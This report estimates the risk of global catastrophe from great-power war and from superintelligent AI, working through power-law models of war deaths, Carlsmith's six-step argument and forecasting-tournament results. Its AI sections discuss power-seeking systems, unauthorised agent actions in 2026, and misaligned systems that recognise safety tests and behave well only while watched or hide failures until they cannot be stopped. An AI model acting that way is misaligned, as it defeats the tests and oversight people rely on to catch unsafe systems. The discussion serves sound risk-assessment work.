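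Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, considered three explanations for why some wars become so large: they might begin with intense fighting, last unusually long, or grow more intense as they go on. For wars from 1946 to 2008, they compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's. Fighting was about as likely to intensify as to die down. Each extra year of war carried about a 10% chance that the yearly death toll would double and a 1% chance that it would grow tenfold or more. In simulations without these jumps, wars between states never became as large as the real ones.

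They found that once a civil war was killing more than about 500 people a year, it became somewhat more likely to de-escalate. They found no such tendency in large wars between states, which can conscript, tax and call on allies. If that is right, there is no size at which a war between great powers tends to stop.

The evidence that nothing restrains escalation in interstate wars is thin, however. Only 18 interstate wars in the data lasted more than a year, giving 97 year-to-year changes, compared with 1,415 for civil wars. Clauset and colleagues therefore applied the civil-war pattern to interstate wars, multiplied the starting size by twenty and, in the version that fitted best, let the fighting change twice a year. They note that other versions fit too. Their model shows that escalation could have produced the great wars of the past, but it can't show how a war between nuclear powers would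 end.

### From past wars to a catastrophe

The formula gives a first estimate of the chance that a war kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. If one civilian dies for every soldier, a rough historical average, a war on that scale would kill about 400 million people in battle. Under the formula, each new war has a chance of about 0.0016, or 1 in 600, of growing that large. A new interstate war has begun every 1.91 years on average, so about 39 should begin by 2100. The chance that at least one of them reaches the threshold is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^39, or roughly 6%.

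The 6% estimate is sensitive to small errors in Clauset's exponent. Moving the exponent by its standard error of 0.07 changes the estimate to 3% or 13%, depending on the direction. The estimate also depends on how many civilians die for each soldier. At the Second World War's ratio of about three to one, the estimate would be 9%.

A cruder method gives a lower figure. None of the ten or so great-power wars of the past five centuries killed a tenth of humanity. With no such catastrophes in ten wars, the Jeffreys prior implies about a 4.5% chance that the next war would kill that large a share. Multiplying this by Clare's updated 43% chance of a great-power war by 2100 gives about 2%. That is probably too low, because nearly all of the past wars were fought without nuclear weapons.

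A war that caused human extinction would be much further outside the historical record. Braumoeller calculated from his own fit to the data that at least 3 wars in 10,000 would kill 8 billion people in battle, and Clauset's numbers give almost the same answer. Clare doubled this rate to allow for civilian deaths. If wars keep starting every two years, this implies a 2.3% chance of extinction over 77 years. If wars start a fifth as often and are half as likely to reach that size, the chance is 0.23%. Weighting the two scenarios at 35% and 65%, as before, gives just under 1%.

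There are good reasons to doubt that the law holds for wars this large. It gives a positive probability to a war that kills 80 billion people, ten times as many as exist, so it must fail above some size. It also implies that a war which kills a tenth of humanity has about a 30% chance of going on to kill everyone. That seems far too high, because many of the survivors would be far from the fighting and governments would have strong reasons to stop. The law also gives every war the same chance of growing, so a border clash between Belize and Guatemala would be as likely to end in a world war as one between China and India.

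Other curves fit the data on the same wars about as well. In 2009 Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman compared the power law with several alternatives and found no strong reason to prefer it. Under most of the alternatives, enormous wars are much less likely. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky have argued that the largest wars are rarer than the power law implies, perhaps because public pressure to stop grows as more people are drawn in, or because such wars become too complicated to run.

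But past wars could also understate the danger. For most of the period in the data, armies could not have killed people on every continent, however long they fought, but with nuclear and biological weapons they might be able to. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that were either very improbable in the past or have no precedent, which makes any estimate deeply uncertain.

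### Grilo's much lower estimate

Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of curve. Grilo took the Correlates of War figures for combatants killed in each year from 1816 to 2014 and divided them by world population. To study the extreme end, he kept only the deadliest tenth of years and used software to fit 111 types of curve to them. For each curve, he calculated the chance that a war would kill everyone within a year, assuming that combatants make up half of all war deaths. The median for the 100 best-fitting curves was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about once in 16 trillion years.

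One of his curves, a power law, gave 0.0122% a year, almost exactly the 0.0124% implied by Clare's estimate. Another, the generalised Pareto, is a standard choice for the extreme end of a distribution and can have a maximum size. When it was fitted to these years, that maximum was below the size of the human population, so the curve gave exactly zero. The two curves are nearly the same over the range of wars that have happened and differ only outside that range, where there are no data.

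Grilo supports his figure by checking Clare's. Across the curves he tried, Clare's annual extinction risk implies that a war that kills a tenth of humanity in a year has at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. Grilo thought this probability was far too high. Clare replied that it was high but "perhaps not ludicrously high", and acknowledged that his own estimate might be about ten times too large.

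He would not lower the estimate nearly as far as Grilo did, though. A risk of one in 16 trillion years is hard to reconcile with a world that has thousands of nuclear warheads, continuing research on biological weapons and several disputes that could set nuclear powers against each other. Grilo answered that his figure was only a starting point based on history and that evidence about weapons could raise it, but he thought only extraordinary evidence could raise it enough to matter.

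A commenter also criticized how Grilo combined the curves, arguing that when several models fit equally well, the right summary is close to their average, not their median. If even one curve in a hundred gives a real chance of extinction and nobody can rule that curve out, the risk can't be one in trillions. In the same discussion, Grilo calculated that the average extinction risk across his 100 curves is 0.132% a year, which is 20 billion times his median. Over 77 years, that comes to about a 10% chance of extinction, ten times Clare's figure. Grilo rejects the average because a few extreme curves dominate it. That is a reasonable worry, but the median has the opposite fault of not reflecting how high the highest curves go.

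The data are a more basic problem. The deadliest tenth of 199 years is about twenty years, and twelve of those fall in the two world wars, so treating them as separate observations makes the sample look larger than it is. In the worst year, war killed 0.15% of the world's population in combat, or 0.3% including civilians, so the curves have to extend to more than three hundred times the highest death rate in the record. Clauset, who commented on a draft, told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". His objection to extrapolating this far also applies to Clare's 1%. Grilo says his own estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

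Another commenter asked whether the same method would show that AI is harmless. Machines such as cars and factory equipment kill a tiny share of the population each year, and a curve fitted to those deaths would put the probability of extinction by machine near zero. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, because advanced AI is more like a new species than like a car. He thought past wars were a much better guide to future wars. They probably are, but a nuclear war could differ from the wars of 1816 to 2014 in ways that make extinction more likely. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, many orders of magnitude above Grilo's median.

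### Near misses and wars nobody could record

A count of past wars leaves out the near misses. Several occurred during the Cold War, such as when a U-2 strayed off course in 1962 and when faulty computers or satellites gave false warnings of an attack. According to 80,000 Hours, such malfunctions have become less common as the equipment has improved.

How much these incidents should raise the estimate depends on how close each one came to war, which nobody knows. If there were ten and each had a 5% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war was 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. At 1% each, it was just under 10%. It is very unlikely that all ten came as close as the most dramatic accounts suggest, because if each had a 50% chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all ten without one was about 1 in 1,000. A long list of near misses without a war is evidence that accidents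 happen often but that people usually catch them in time.

There may also be a bias in the record, because a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to write it down. Suppose each year carried a 1% chance of a great-power war with survivors and a separate 1% chance of one without. Anyone still alive after 81 years would have a 44% chance of looking back on unbroken peace, since 0.99^81 is 0.44. If the yearly risk of the war without survivors were zero, or 5%, the figure would still be 44%. The peace since 1945 is therefore good evidence about wars that leave survivors, but on this reasoning it gives no direct information about a war that would leave none. (Philosophers disagree about whether our being alive should itself count as evidence that the risk was low.)

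Grilo doubts that this bias distorts his results much. A war that killed 5% or 20% of humanity in a year would have left plenty of people to record it, but no such war has happened. If wars grow by degrees, the absence of wars this large is evidence that far deadlier ones are unlikely. His argument works well for conventional war but less well for a large nuclear exchange, which might go from thousands of deaths to hundreds of millions in a day. The bias hardly matters for most great-power wars, because nearly all of them would leave most people alive.

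### Adjusting for conditions in late 2026

The historical rate of great-power war is an average over calm and dangerous periods, and the present looks more dangerous than average in several ways. 80,000 Hours describes relations between the United States and China as deteriorating, with rivalry over trade, influence and AI. The dispute over Taiwan has already disrupted cooperation on other matters, as when China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in 2022 because of what it saw as American aggression there. Chinese and Indian soldiers killed each other on their countries' disputed border in 2020–21.

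Russia's invasion of Ukraine has left an estimated one million people dead or wounded and brought relations between Washington and Moscow to their lowest point since the Cold War. NATO countries arm Ukraine and border Russia, which creates many opportunities for an accident. Arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. Russia also reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after the invasion.

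Other signs suggest a lower risk. The world had over 64,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has around 10,000 now. The Metaculus forecasts for a US-Russia war and for a third world war have also fallen.

One way to adjust for present tensions is to multiply the annual risk. Clare's method gives a 19% chance of war by 2050, or about 0.9% a year. If present tensions double the annual risk for ten years, the chance of a war by 2050 rises to 26%. If they double it for the whole period, the chance rises to 34%, close to the one in three that 80,000 Hours now gives. Someone who thinks today's dangers are serious and will last would therefore give about that figure.

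Doubling may be too much, however. The five-century average already includes the years before both world wars, and the record since 1945 includes four decades of the Cold War. Someone who starts from the postwar record should raise the estimate only if today is more dangerous than those decades were on average, which is far from obvious. A range of 20% to 35% by 2050 seems reasonable for a great-power war of any size. (It leaves aside any effect of AI on the chance of war.)

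The uncertainty grows quickly with the size of the war. For any great-power war by 2050, the simple estimates from history run from 12% to 38%, a factor of about three. For one that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the power law gives about 6%, while Grilo's median for a loss that large in a single year is about 1 in 400,000 over the same period. For extinction, the estimates differ by a factor of two billion. Grilo's figures are probably much too low, but we can't tell by how much from past wars alone. A defensible starting range for the risk that war kills a tenth of humanity before 2100 is 2% to 13%. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how far the fighting would spread.

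## Estimating the risk from superintelligent AI without past cases

Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so there are no past disasters to count. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while states have nuclear weapons. A step risk comes mostly from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent system, so an annual rate is a poor starting point for estimating the risk from AI.

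The same paper's guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. Little evidence supports either number. People who want a firmer estimate usually look for similar cases, break the risk into steps, or use evidence from existing, weaker AI systems.

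### Similar cases give very different answers

Major new technologies are one possible reference class. None has yet killed a tenth of humanity within five years. If there have been twenty such technologies, the Jeffreys prior, used above for wars, gives the next one a 2.4% chance of doing so (½ ÷ 21). If there have been a hundred, the chance is 0.5%. So the estimate depends on choices unrelated to AI, such as whether to count steam engines and railways as one technology or two.

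Another possible class is feared technologies that turned out to be safe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith wrote that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further and see more use than they had by 2021. This class is reassuring only because it leaves out every feared technology that did cause harm. Fossil fuels, for example, are still warming the climate, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Some feared technologies, such as human cloning, may have stayed safe because people held back from using them, and those cases are reassuring about AI only if people will hold back again.

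Comparing AI with a more capable species gives a much higher figure. The fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, and many writers attribute this to our intelligence. If we treat this as a single case in which the less intelligent species lost control, the Jeffreys prior gives a 75% chance that the same would happen to us. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them, and counting that pair as a second case lowers the estimate to 50%. He thinks it matters more that chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can decide much of how they build and train an AI.

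Encounters between human societies provide more cases, with mixed results. European states conquered most of the Americas but never conquered Japan. To use these cases, a forecaster has to decide whether weapons, disease or organisation determined the outcomes, and then which of those advantages a superintelligent AI would have.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that no event has a single correct reference class, but that the choice of class affects the estimate far more for some events than for others. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses. For a great-power war by 2050, the estimates above ranged from 12% to 38%. For superintelligent AI, the reference classes in this section give estimates from 0.5% to 75%, a factor of 150.

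Forecasters have no neutral way to choose among these reference classes. Comparing AI with past technologies treats it as a tool, while comparing it with a new species treats it as an agent with its own aims. Much of the disagreement about superintelligent AI is over which of these it would behave like, so a forecaster's choice of class mostly reflects what they already believed.

### Carlsmith's six steps

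Carlsmith instead divides the risk into six claims about the world before 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier claims are true. The claims concern AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed. A system could fit this description and still fall well short of superintelligence.

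1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). His main doubt is that narrower tools might do most of the work without making plans of their own.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%). Testing should catch many bad systems, though some might behave well only until someone deploys them.
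4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Carlsmith rounds his estimate of the risk to 5% and calls it highly unstable. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he has been thinking about.

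The fifth step is less likely than the fourth because a trillion dollars in damage is a fairly low threshold for a global disaster. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. An AI system trying to take over would also have to beat the computer security of its time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. Any factories it needed to make more chips would cost billions of dollars and be hard to hide. People would also have reason to recall products, pass laws and sign treaties after each failure. However, a developer who accepted slower or weaker AI for the sake of safety could lose out to a less careful one.

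In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%. Progress in AI can't account for all of that change, because even if the first two steps had become certain, his other figures would give only 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about one of the later steps, or about disasters the six steps leave out.

### How small disagreements multiply

Suppose a sceptic gives each step a probability 15 points lower than Carlsmith's, and a pessimist gives each one a probability 15 points higher, up to a maximum of 100%. Neither would seem unreasonable on any single step. The table also shows the median answers of superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them to review the report, and Carlsmith (2023) published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking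 AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step | Sceptic (invented) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Pessimist (invented) | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible by 2070 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 65% | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 25% | 40% | 55% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 80% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 25% | 40% | 55% | 5% |
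| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 80% | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **0.8%** | **5.1%** | **18%** | **0.2%** |

The sceptic and the pessimist differ by at most 30 percentage points on any step, but their totals differ by a factor of more than twenty. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures of his own, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

The superforecasters' total is about one twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's, even though they were more worried than he was about the first three steps. Multiplying the first four numbers gives similar chances of a trillion dollars of damage, 14% on Carlsmith's figures and 10% on theirs. Given damage on that scale, though, Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 38% and they put it at 2%. They mostly disagree about whether people could contain a serious failure once it had begun. Part of the gap is a dispute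 over values. Carlsmith describes the sixth step, which concerns how bad a future controlled by AI would be, as largely a question of ethics, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters there.

### What multiplying can get wrong

The superforecasters also directly estimated the probability of all six steps together at 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. The medians for the separate steps may come from different people, so perhaps no single forecaster gave all the answers in the table. But critics of Carlsmith's method say it tends to produce totals that are too low, and some of their reasons are easy to show with numbers.

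The steps are linked, so multiplying their separate probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, steps three, four and five are each 80% likely, and if it is easy, each is 20% likely. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. The correct chance that all three happen is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26%. A careful forecaster would reason that if step three happens, AI is probably hard to control, and would then put the fourth step at 68% and, if that happens too, the fifth at 76%. Carlsmith asks for this kind of reasoning, but people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

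People also hesitate to give any claim a probability near 100%. If six steps each deserve 95% and a cautious forecaster gives each 85%, their combined probability falls from 74% to 38%. The error grows with the number of steps. As a check, Carlsmith condensed his argument to three steps and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The framing of the question can also raise the risk estimate. If a good outcome needs five separate successes and each is 80% likely, the chance of a good outcome is 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of failure. Listing everything that has to happen for an outcome tends to make that outcome look unlikely, whether it is disaster or safety. Estimating the final outcome directly avoids the multiplication, but it can hide how many things have to happen first.

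Carlsmith's total also excludes catastrophes caused by people who misuse AI or by misaligned systems that do harm without seeking power, though he adds a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit his steps. If loss of control had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, misuse 3% and a seizure of power by a small group 2%, and the three were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 9.7%.

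His estimate may also be too high. The argument describes a very specific future, and he suspects that such forecasts are usually wrong, often in ways nobody had considered. Most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both problems, but could only do so roughly.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses a range for each step instead of a single number. When several very uncertain numbers are multiplied, at least one is often low, so most combinations give a small product and a few give a large one. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Whether a decision should rely on the typical result or the average of all results is a separate question.

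### How far new evidence should move an estimate

Existing AI systems provide some evidence about each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists finding software vulnerabilities and carrying out complex plans without help among current systems' abilities. That makes Carlsmith's first two steps more likely than they seemed in 2021, and it largely answers the doubt about whether planning would be useful. But progress in capabilities can at most roughly double his estimate, to 9.9%. Any further rise has to come from evidence about whether people can control these systems.

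The likelihood ratio is a way to work out how much such evidence should count. It divides the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several unauthorised actions by AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026. Carlsmith's third step, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, has a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, since early agents would probably have faults in either case. The incidents are then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise to even. This raises the probability of the third step to 50% and Carlsmith's total from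 5.1% to 6.4%.

Someone who thinks such incidents would have been unlikely if control were easy, with a probability of, say, 18%, gets a ratio of 5. The third step then rises to 77% and the total to 9.9%. People who agree on exactly what the agents did can therefore disagree about how worrying it is, because they had different expectations beforehand. Someone who was already expecting such incidents should change their estimate very little.

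Applying the ratio again for every new incident would be a mistake. Ten incidents at 1.5 each would raise the probability of the third step from 40% to 97%. That would be right only if each incident were independent evidence, but the incidents involve similar systems, trained by similar companies using similar methods. After the first few, more such incidents are likely whether or not the underlying problem is hard to fix. A growing count may also mean only that companies are running more agents or have become more willing to report incidents.

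Incidents can also lower the risk by frightening people into action. Carlsmith calls such early failures warning shots, and they are one of his main reasons for thinking the fourth step might not happen. If the events of 2026 raised the third step from 40% to 50% but led to safety measures that cut the fourth from 65% to 52%, his total would not change. But he doesn't assume people will respond well. Governments began discussing climate change at a high level in the late 1960s, and he notes that it was still getting worse more than fifty years later.

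A successful safety test is harder to interpret than an incident, and it becomes weaker evidence of safety as AI systems get better at recognising tests. Suppose a well-behaved system passes 95% of the time and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time. A pass would cut a 40% chance of misalignment to 12%. But if the misaligned system can recognise a test and behave well during it, it might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would cut the chance of misalignment only to 39%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats this kind of awareness as a precondition for the danger, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts already worry about it in current tests.

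### Why small incidents may say little about large disasters

Small events are sometimes a good guide to large ones. Astronomers have records of thousands of small asteroid impacts, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers can use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often a much larger asteroid will hit. Wars are a less reliable case, but their recorded sizes range from about a thousand battle deaths to almost 17 million, so researchers can at least fit a curve to them. The AI incidents of 2026 were all small compared with a global catastrophe, and they don't show how quickly the probability falls as the harm gets larger.

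The causes may also differ. An agent that breaks out during a test today may do so clumsily enough that people notice. A more capable system might foresee being noticed and wait until it could no longer be stopped. Carlsmith points out that a system needs similar understanding to see the benefits of power and to avoid getting caught, so the period of obvious failures could be short or might never come. Fewer incidents could then mean either that developers had solved the problem or that the systems had become better at hiding it.

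If Anyone Builds It gives a pessimistic version of this argument. It describes imaginary nuclear plants that become more profitable as their owners enrich the uranium further, until at some unknown level the fuel ignites the atmosphere. The owners would learn very little from years of safe operation about whether the next increase is safe. But the analogy assumes a sudden threshold, and whether AI has one is disputed. Carlsmith thinks that if capabilities grow gradually, we may see increasingly severe failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, that people contain and learn from.

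The 2026 incidents also mainly concern a point on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters already agreed, since they show that AI agents sometimes take serious actions nobody authorised. The remaining dispute is about whether people could stop a much more capable system, and success in stopping weaker ones is only modest evidence about that.

### Are these probabilities fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. They accept that companies and researchers may find the forecasts useful, but argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify this to those who disagree. They see only three ways to justify a probability. It could come from past cases, but AI has no good reference class. It could come from a reliable theory, as part of the estimate of asteroid risk does, but no such theory exists for technological progress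 and politics. Or it could come from someone's judgement, but those judgements vary enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group at 0.12%.

They argue that a good track record can't settle who is right, because it is almost no evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it. The other does too, except that he reports 1% for anything less likely than that, so he exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

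They also suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring methods give an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to report higher numbers. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

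If nobody can estimate the existential risk from AI, it is also hard to know whether restricting AI development would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor say it probably would, but a reader pointed out beneath their essay that this is also a claim about an unprecedented future. The reader suggested that policies should also be good ones if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is a defensible view about government but has no bearing on how large the risk is.

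*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, directly defends the use of probabilities. According to a summary posted beneath it, probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and they work well alongside scenario planning. The first point is a weaker defense than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting AI milestones but object that skill at this may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

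Carlsmith had already given what is probably the best answer. Whatever a government does about AI, it acts as if the risk were above or below some level, even if it never states one. Writing down a number for each step at least shows where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the difficulty of building safe systems and much less worried about containing unsafe ones, which a phrase like "significant risk" would have hidden.

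Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a costly policy on a single figure such as 5%, and their point about track records is strong. But their argument shows only that forecasters could exaggerate rare risks without anyone noticing, not that they do. Their standard would also rule out most estimates of the risk of the worst wars, since a war that killed a tenth of humanity would be unprecedented too. Few people would conclude that governments should ignore the possibility of such a war.

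### What AI risk models still lack

Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each, and combined the estimates. Jackson and colleagues asked 22 experts at a workshop what it would take to do the same for AI. The method works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail. AI systems can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can write a complete list.

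The most serious gap is that nobody can check the models against real outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but these AI catastrophes have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues say that near misses are poorly documented. They suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can run an experiment to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the model's assumption. It would also help if a neutral body took confidential incident reports from companies, as NASA does from airlines and pilots.

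The inputs to risk estimates are also weak. Most tests of AI systems show whether a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Experts can fill the gap with their own estimates, though few people know enough about both AI and the relevant field. Some researchers now use AI systems in place of the experts, which is cheaper but means relying on the same kind of system they are trying to assess.

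Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling these links properly takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten possible links between pairs and ten inputs have 45. Any model covers only some scenarios, so the workshop participants thought that many results were best read as lower bounds on the risk. Such results are useful for deciding which safeguards to build first, but not for showing that a system is safe.

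Even a good model of this kind might not be enough to estimate the risk from superintelligent AI. The work that Jackson and colleagues describe mostly covers people using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it covers only part of the risk of losing control. The legal thresholds for a catastrophe are also far below the death of a tenth of humanity. California's law on advanced AI counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

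For now, Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is a reasonable starting point for the risk that AI causes a catastrophe before 2100, although he was estimating something slightly different. His figures stop at 2070 and leave out misuse, which both make them too low. He was also estimating the risk that humanity permanently loses power, rather than the risk that a tenth of humanity dies. The top of his range is forty times the bottom, compared with about six times for a war on the same scale. His range also comes almost entirely from judgement, unlike the range for war.

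## Gathering expert forecasts and deciding how much weight they deserve

Past wars suggest a 2% to 13% chance that war kills a tenth of humanity before 2100, and arguments about AI suggest a 1% to 40% chance of a catastrophe. Expert forecasts are one way to check both ranges. But most forecasting studies cover only one danger, so a gap between an AI figure and a war figure may exist only because different people answered. The main exception is a 2022 tournament in which the same people answered matching questions about AI and nuclear weapons.

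### A tournament that covered both dangers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. They made forecasts, compared them in teams, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions about the years after 2030 it rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

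In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is also the threshold this report uses. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The AI medians below come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute published the nuclear medians separately.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in that field |
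|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% (30 AI experts) |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 4% | 8% (13 nuclear experts) |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% (29 AI experts) |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% (13 nuclear experts) |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one from AI, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. The experts' figures were higher for AI on both measures. However, the AI experts and the nuclear experts were different people, so their figures are a weaker guide to which danger is larger.

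Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure shows why the superforecasters' order changes. Their numbers imply that a catastrophe from AI has about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear one. The experts' numbers give 25% and 7%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Participants pointed out that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have much reason to bomb remote Pacific islands. Both nuclear figures are far below the 30% that the power law for wars implies, so the forecasters seem to share the doubts about extending that law to the largest wars.

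The tournament's nuclear question, like the nuclear category in RAND's assessment, does not match great-power war exactly, and it also covers nuclear terrorism. The AI question covers any kind of AI, not only superintelligent AI. A nuclear war started by an AI system could count under both questions. Neither question would cover a permanent seizure of power that killed few people.

### What the participants disagreed about

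Forecasters looking for a base rate for nuclear catastrophe found that it was zero. Some then used the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible rate after *n* years without an event at 3/*n* a year, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. For 77 years, that gives 3.9% a year, while the Jeffreys prior gives a best estimate of 0.65% from the same record. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and then had to judge how often such a use would grow into a catastrophe. One team reported that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

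They disagreed even more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could starve a tenth of humanity. Others doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, and suspected that campaigners for disarmament had produced many of the frightening models. This may be why the two groups' forecasts differed by only a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by a factor of seven for nuclear extinction.

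On AI, they argued about whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive in time and whether they could kill so many people. Sceptics said the logistics would be extremely hard, people would fight back, and an AI would gain little from hunting down people in remote places. The more worried participants replied that a system could use biological weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

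The first of these disagreements greatly affects the ranking. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and they gave 3% for extinction by 2200. The AI experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%, so their low risk estimate came partly from expecting AI to progress slowly.

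If the superforecasters' forecast of an AI catastrophe rose by the same proportion when they assumed AGI, it would go from 2.13% to about 9%. The increase would probably be smaller, because weaker AI systems account for part of the 2.13%. But the forecast would only have to rise by a factor of 1.9 to exceed the 4% for nuclear weapons. Someone who expects AGI well before 2070 therefore can't rely on the superforecasters' view that nuclear weapons are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

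### Later studies of nuclear war

Two years later, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed far more nuclear experts about a smaller disaster. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, they asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median forecast was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among members of the American public.

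The researchers tried to avoid recruiting only people who agreed with one another. They emailed 514 specialists directly, required several years of relevant experience, and asked people to nominate two colleagues who would share their views and two who wouldn't. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys. Still, very few of the experts were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, although several of the rivalries in the study involve those regions.

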